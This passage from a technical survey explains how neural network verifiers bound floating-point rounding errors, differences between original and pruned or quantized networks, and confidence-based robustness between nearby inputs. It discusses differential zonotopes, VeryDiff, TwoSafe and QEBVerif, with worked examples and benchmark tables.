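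Other sound methods have handled only smaller networks. FMIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming, was evaluated on images of 7 by 7 pixels. Another approach translates the network into C and checks it with a program verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. Edoardo Manino and colleagues built a benchmark for this approach, but the program verifiers solved few of the problems, even though the networks had at most 170,000 parameters, compared with 216,000 in Murray's smallest network.

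### Does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

Murray's experiments suggest that rounding is negligible at practical radii for a network that its owner trained in the usual way and runs in single precision. A false certificate requires a rounding error larger than the margin by which the check passes, and the errors in these networks were tiny. Proofs in double precision have an even larger margin for error.

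A proof in real arithmetic does not show how large the rounding error is. Murray's certifier returned nearly the same results for the ordinary networks and the altered ones. Anyone who receives a network from someone else, or who wants a guarantee rather than just evidence from a failed search, therefore needs a separate bound on its rounding error. In single precision, Murray's check takes only 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after an initial computation of 5 to 91 seconds for each image network.

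Rounding error is less negligible at lower precision, even for ordinary networks. The largest half-precision counterexamples had a radius of 9 · 10⁻³, which is no longer far below the radii of 0.141 to 0.3 in the standard tests. Murray's method and GPUPoly give no useful bounds at half precision. Many accelerators reduce the error by multiplying 16-bit numbers but adding the products in single precision. Murray suggests modeling this, but his current theory does not cover it.

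A proof for floating-point arithmetic also depends on the machine following the rules it assumes. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces very small single-precision results with 0, contrary to the usual floating-point standard. He derived larger error constants for this case, but without a machine-checked proof. Fused operations and special hardware formats would need their own error models.

### The triplet of values and errors in a network

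Like FLUCTUAT's triplet, Murray's method separates the real value from the error, but it describes all the errors in a layer by one number, D, instead of affine forms, so its bound can't account for errors that cancel. Suppose an earlier layer leaves an unknown error of at most d in x₁, and the next layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, both positive. Both values contain the same error from x₁, so if the output is their difference, that error cancels, apart from new rounding. In affine forms, both errors are dμ₁ and their difference is 0. With norms, the two errors together have size at most √2 · d and the output layer can amplify them by up to √2, so the bound is 2d.

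According to Murray, *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network's floating-point output is exactly what a network with slightly different parameters would return in real arithmetic. But the analysis bounds the error for one given input and assumes that no overflow occurs, while a robustness proof needs a bound for every input in a region.

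The rules for the triplet would carry over to ReLU networks with little change. An affine layer multiplies both the value forms and the error forms by its weights, then adds new rounding errors. Where the real and machine values are both positive, the ReLU leaves the error e as it is, and where both are negative, the error becomes 0. Otherwise, the new error lies between 0 and e. If |e| is at most E, the form

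e/2 + (E/2)μ

covers it, with a new error symbol μ.

The difficulty would be the number of symbols, because every neuron whose computation rounds would add at least one, even if its real value needs no new symbol. On the largest MNIST network in DeepZ's experiments, with 88,500 hidden neurons, an analyzer would have to merge most of these symbols and lose some of the cancellation they record. Debbas, Goubault and Putot have used zonotopes for the larger errors that come from storing a network's weights and activations as low-bit integers.

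## Bounding the difference between two networks

After testing a network, engineers often prune it by deleting small weights, or quantize it by storing its weights and activations as low-bit integers, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. These changes are usually much larger than the floating-point errors in the previous section, but they raise the same question of how far apart the outputs of the original and altered networks can be for any input in a region. A similar question is how far apart one network's outputs can be for two nearby inputs.

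Computing each network's output range separately gives a loose bound on their difference. Suppose the original network returns x and the altered copy returns 0.9x, for x in [−1, 1]. The ranges are [−1, 1] and [−0.9, 0.9], so subtracting them allows a difference of up to 1.9 in absolute value. If both outputs use the same symbol ε₁ for the input, the difference is ε₁ − 0.9ε₁ = 0.1ε₁, which is at most 0.1 in absolute value.

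Shared input symbols are enough for affine networks, but not for ReLU networks. Take the two-neuron network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) from earlier sections, with inputs in [−1, 1], and a copy z whose second neuron computes x₁ − 0.9x₂ instead. Relaxing each unstable neuron separately gives

y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄
z = 0.975 + ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ + 0.5ε₅ + 0.475ε₆.

In y − z the terms with ε₁ cancel, but the last two symbols of each form remain, so the computed range is [−2, 2.05], although the true difference is never more than 0.1. Even the first neuron, which is identical in both networks, contributes up to 1 in either direction, because the analysis treats ε₃ and ε₅ as independent. The analyzer could safely use one symbol for both, but not for ε₄ and ε₆, which represent slightly different errors.

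### Propagating the difference itself

Teuber, Kern and colleagues avoid this with differential zonotopes in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). Their tool, VeryDiff, passes three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for the difference. FLUCTUAT's triplet similarly keeps the error separate from the value. Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced differential verification in 2020, using linear bounds instead of zonotopes.

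Write x and x′ for the values that enter a layer in the two networks, and Δ for x − x′. If the layer computes W₁x + b₁ in one network and W₂x′ + b₂ in the other, the new difference is

W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)x′ + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term propagates the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms add the difference that this layer introduces. If the two networks have similar weights, all the terms are small.

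At a ReLU, each of the two corresponding neurons can be negative, positive or unstable, which makes nine cases. The table gives the difference max(0, x) − max(0, x′) in each:

| | x′ negative | x′ positive | x′ unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| x negative | 0 | −x′ | −max(0, x′) |
| x positive | x | Δ | Δ − max(0, −x′) |
| x unstable | max(0, x) | Δ + max(0, −x) | between 0 and Δ |

The four cases without an unstable neuron are exact. If one neuron is unstable and the other is negative, the analyzer reuses the form already computed for the unstable neuron. If one is unstable and the other is positive, it relaxes max(0, −x) or max(0, −x′) as it would any ReLU, with a new noise symbol.

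When both neurons are unstable, let Δ have the range [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The analyzer uses the slope λ = u/(u − l) and the form

λΔ + λ · (−l) − μ + με_new, where μ = ½ max(−l, u).

For a range [−d, d] this is Δ/2 + (d/2)ε_new. The same form would carry a rounding error through a ReLU. The new error depends on how far apart the two neurons can be, not on how widely each varies.

In the example, the first neurons have Δ = 0, so they contribute nothing. The second neurons have Δ = −0.1ε₂, which becomes −0.05ε₂ + 0.05ε₇. The bound on the difference is exact:

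| Method | Bound on y − z |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the ranges of the two zonotopes | [−4, 4.05] |
| Subtracting the forms, with shared input symbols | [−2, 2.05] |
| Differential zonotope | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| Exact | [−0.1, 0.1] |

### When two classifiers agree

The simplest equivalence property requires every output of the two networks to agree within a tolerance. VeryDiff checks this using the ranges of the differential zonotope. If the ranges are too wide, it splits the input box in half and tries again. It doesn't split on neurons, so it may never finish on some problems. Teuber and colleagues report that it was typically more than ten times as fast as the competing tool in eight of nine comparisons, and 4.5 times as fast in the ninth.

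For classifiers, a more natural property is that both networks choose the same class. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding a violation of this property is NP-complete. In their experiments, tighter bounds on the difference didn't help verify it, contrary to their expectations, and the reason applies to any method that bounds the difference. Suppose the differential zonotope proves that the lead of class A over class B differs by at most 0.3 between the networks. If the first network chooses A, its lead is at least 0, so the second network's lead is at least −0.3, which doesn't rule out a change of class. To rule that out, the bound would have to exclude every decrease in the lead, however small, but the second network will almost always have a smaller lead on some inputs.

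The bound becomes useful if the first network has to be confident. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. If class A has a probability of at least p, every other class has at most 1 − p, so A's score leads by at least

ln(p/(1 − p)).

This is 0.41 for p = 0.6 and 2.20 for p = 0.9. In the example, a lead of 0.41 that can fall by at most 0.3 stays positive, so the networks agree on every input that the first one classifies with at least 60% confidence. Teuber and colleagues propose this as a new equivalence property. It can hold over large parts of the input space, even though a pruned network will almost certainly disagree with the original somewhere in them. The property relies on the confidence of the original network, which the engineers already trust. If the original is confident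 but wrong, the proof only guarantees that the pruned network makes the same mistake.

General verifiers can also compare two networks by treating them as one larger network that computes both outputs. On the confidence-based property, VeryDiff proved more than four times as many queries as α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 verification competition. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, the median speedup was more than 300-fold. VeryDiff's developers ran these comparisons on networks with similar weights. The method has no such advantage if someone trains the second network from scratch, because W₁ − W₂ is then as large as the weights.

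### One network and two nearby inputs

Global robustness requires a network to assign the same class to any two nearby inputs, but no useful classifier can satisfy this, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale and colleagues therefore apply the requirement only when the network is confident. In the asymmetric version of the property, if the network is confident about one input, it must assign the same class to every input within a distance d of it. The symmetric version applies only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose that changing a few pixels changes the network's output from dog with 95% confidence to cat with 60%. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version suits a system that passes uncertain cases to a person.

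The weights are now the same in both executions, but the inputs differ, so the analyzer has to describe all pairs of inputs at most d apart. For an input in [0, 1] and d = 0.1, using the form 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ for both would imply that they are always equal. Two independent forms would let them differ by 1. Adding 0.1ε₂ to the second input would let it leave the permitted range. Athavale and colleagues instead use

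x = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃
Δ = 0.05ε₂ − 0.05ε₃.

These forms cover exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that are at most 0.1 apart. If the analyzer cut the input range at 0.5 and checked the halves separately, it would miss pairs on opposite sides of the cut, such as 0.48 and 0.52. Splitting ε₁ at 0 instead gives the input ranges [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], which overlap enough that both values in any such pair fall within the same range.

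Their tool, TwoSafe, had two hours for each problem. The table includes the LHC network, an ACAS Xu network, and a network (HAR) that recognizes a person's activity from 561 sensor readings:

| Network | d | Confidence | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | no result | proven, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proven, 0.7 s | proven, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | no result | proven, 6,914 s |
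| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proven, 182 s | proven, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | no result | refuted, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | no result | proven, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proven, 2.5 s | proven, 7 s |

The counterexample for HAR at 0.6 also refutes the asymmetric version, on which the tool ran out of memory. The proofs for HAR needed no splitting, while ACAS Xu at 0.6 took 168,798 splits.

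The ACAS Xu results are the weakest. They cover a box in which three of the five inputs vary very little, so they are hardly global. They may also hold only trivially, because the network might never reach the confidence that the property requires in that box. ACAS Xu was the only benchmark where Athavale and colleagues found no input that reaches it.

### A transformer for rounding and clamping

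In the quantized networks that Debbas and colleagues analyze, a hidden value has Q bits, Q − 2 of them after the binary point. With Q = 6, the values run from 0 to 63/16 in steps of 1/16. A neuron computes its weighted sum x in units of one step, rounds it to the nearest integer and clamps the result to the range from 0 to C = 2^Q − 1, with the clamp at 0 replacing the ReLU.

The graph of this function is a staircase between two flat ends. An analyzer could relax the rounding and the clamping one after the other, but this would add two noise symbols per neuron and make the bounds wider. Debbas and colleagues enclose the whole staircase in one strip, λx + μ ± e. Let x have the range [l, u], let r_l and r_u be the rounded endpoints, and let h be the height that the staircase climbs over the range. There are six cases:

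| Range of x | Height h | Slope λ |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely at or below −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Entirely at or above C + ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Between −½ and C + ½ | r_u − r_l | 1 (0 if h = 0) |
| Extends only below −½ | r_u | h/(h − l − ½) |
| Extends only above C + ½ | C − r_l | h/(u − r_l − ½) |
| Extends beyond both | C | C/max(u − ½, C − l − ½) |

If h = 0, the output is constant and e = 0. In all other cases, their formulas for e simplify to

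e = ½(h − λ(h − 1)),

and μ places the strip so that it just contains the staircase.

For example, let C = 3 and let x lie in [−2, 2.2]. The staircase climbs from 0 to 2, so λ = 2/3.5 = 0.571 and

y = 0.571x + 0.429 + 0.714ε_new.

Relaxing the rounding first and the clamping second would give error terms of 0.260 and 0.649, or 0.909 together.

Debbas and colleagues prove that no strip with parallel sides and a nonnegative slope is narrower. Between the clamps, the function jumps by 1 at each step while x stays the same, so the strip needs a height of at least 1, and a height of 1 is enough when the slope is 1. In the clamped cases, the required height is a convex function of the slope, and the slopes in the table minimize it. As with DeepZ's ReLU, choosing the narrowest strip doesn't guarantee the tightest bound on the network's output.

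The constrained version adds two inequalities per neuron, which keep y between the lowest and highest values the staircase takes on the range. A fuller version uses up to four inequalities to describe the smallest convex set around the staircase, with its jumps filled in. The fuller version narrowed the final bounds by less than 0.6% and took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, so Debbas and colleagues recommend the simpler one.

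One method bounds the quantization error by passing one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized network, then subtracting the first from the second. The two zonotopes share no noise symbols, not even for the inputs.

### 150 runs around one point

Debbas and colleagues compare their bounds with those of QEBVerif, a verifier for quantized networks that Yedi Zhang, Fu Song and Jun Sun published in 2023. QEBVerif tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer. If that isn't precise enough, it then uses mixed-integer programming, but the comparison includes only the layer-by-layer stage, in its symbolic form.

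They tested ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits and five input boxes, which makes 150 runs. Each input can vary by r/256 in either direction. The table gives the width of the error bound, averaged over all outputs, networks and bit widths:

| Radius r | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
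| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |
| Average | 361.1 | 230.0 | 145.3 |
| Average time | 0.002 s | 0.382 s | 0.564 s |

QEBVerif's bounds are narrower on average, but the averages mostly reflect the largest boxes, with radius 26 alone accounting for about 60% of each. At the smallest radius, the constrained zonotope's bound is one-sixth as wide as QEBVerif's. Much of the constrained zonotope's advantage in small boxes comes from the coarsest quantization. At radius 6 with 6 bits, its bound is 5.1 wide, against 34.3 for QEBVerif. With 8 bits, its bound is 5.1 wide, against 7.6 for QEBVerif. With 10 bits, QEBVerif's bound is slightly narrower, at 2.8 against 3.7.

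All 150 boxes have the same center, one of the test inputs that come with QEBVerif. The experiments compare the methods across networks, bit widths and radii, but the comparison might differ elsewhere in the input space. The center is also somewhat unusual because one of its coordinates is −0.5, the smallest input that the 8-bit input format can represent, so the quantized network clamps half of every box along that axis. Debbas and colleagues report only the widths of the bounds and don't test whether any bound is narrow enough to prove that the quantized network gives the same advice to the pilot.

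### Why more bits barely help in large boxes

Two of the findings look odd at first. Sharing the input symbols between the two networks barely changed the average width, which was 361.18 with shared symbols and 361.11 without. At radius 19, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the quantization step is a sixteenth as large with 10 bits as with 6.

The method itself partly explains this. If two zonotopes share no symbols, the width of their difference is the sum of their widths. The constraints don't change this, because each one involves only one of the networks. The calculation is therefore equivalent to subtracting two separate output ranges, as in the example with x and 0.9x. As the quantized network gets more bits, its true error tends to 0, but the bound can never be narrower than the original network's output range. In a small box the outputs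 hardly vary, so that range adds little to the bound, which may be why the method does well there.

The relaxation of unstable neurons can explain much of the rest. For a neuron that ranges over [−1, 1], relaxing the original network's ReLU gives an error coefficient of 0.25. The quantized network's coefficient is 0.262 with 6 bits, 0.253 with 8 and 0.251 with 10, so nearly all of it comes from the bend at 0 rather than from rounding. For a neuron that ranges over [1, 2], the ReLU needs no relaxation, and the quantized network's coefficient falls from 0.031 with 6 bits to 0.002 with 10. More bits should therefore help in small boxes, where most neurons are stable, which matches the results at radius 6.

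Sharing input symbols cannot reduce these errors. If an input symbol has coefficients a and b of the same sign in the two output forms, sharing it reduces the width of the difference by 4 min(|a|, |b|). The width hardly changed, so the input coefficients must be small compared with the other terms in at least one of the networks. Unstable neurons have this effect because each one scales down the input terms by its slope and adds a new symbol. However, Debbas and colleagues also enclosed the rounded inputs differently in the version with shared symbols, which adds some error and could hide a small gain. The shared version's bounds were slightly wider at small radii and marginally narrower at large ones.

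At radius 19, at least 62% of the plain zonotope's average width of 512.2 is excess rather than real quantization error. QEBVerif's bound is also sound and has an average width of 194.4, so the true error varies by at most that much on average. Adding constraints to the zonotope removes 36% of its width, all of which must be ReLU relaxation error because the constraints exclude only impossible values.

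Most of the remaining width also seems to come from ReLU relaxation, but Debbas and colleagues don't draw this conclusion or report how much each group of noise symbols contributes. Clamping could also contribute. At all three bit widths, the quantized network clamps hidden values at about 4, while the original network doesn't limit them, so the resulting error, like the error from ReLU relaxation, would hardly depend on the number of bits. Adding up the coefficients by origin, as FLUCTUAT does for program lines, would help determine how much each cause contributes.

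A differential zonotope for quantized networks might avoid much of the excess. As long as the upper clamp isn't active, the quantized neuron's output is within half a step of what a ReLU would return. If Δ is the difference before the activation, the difference afterward lies between 0 and Δ, plus or minus half a step. Such a transformer would add an error that shrinks as the quantization step and Δ shrink, even for unstable neurons. Debbas and colleagues cite the work on differential zonotopes but do not combine it with their own transformer.
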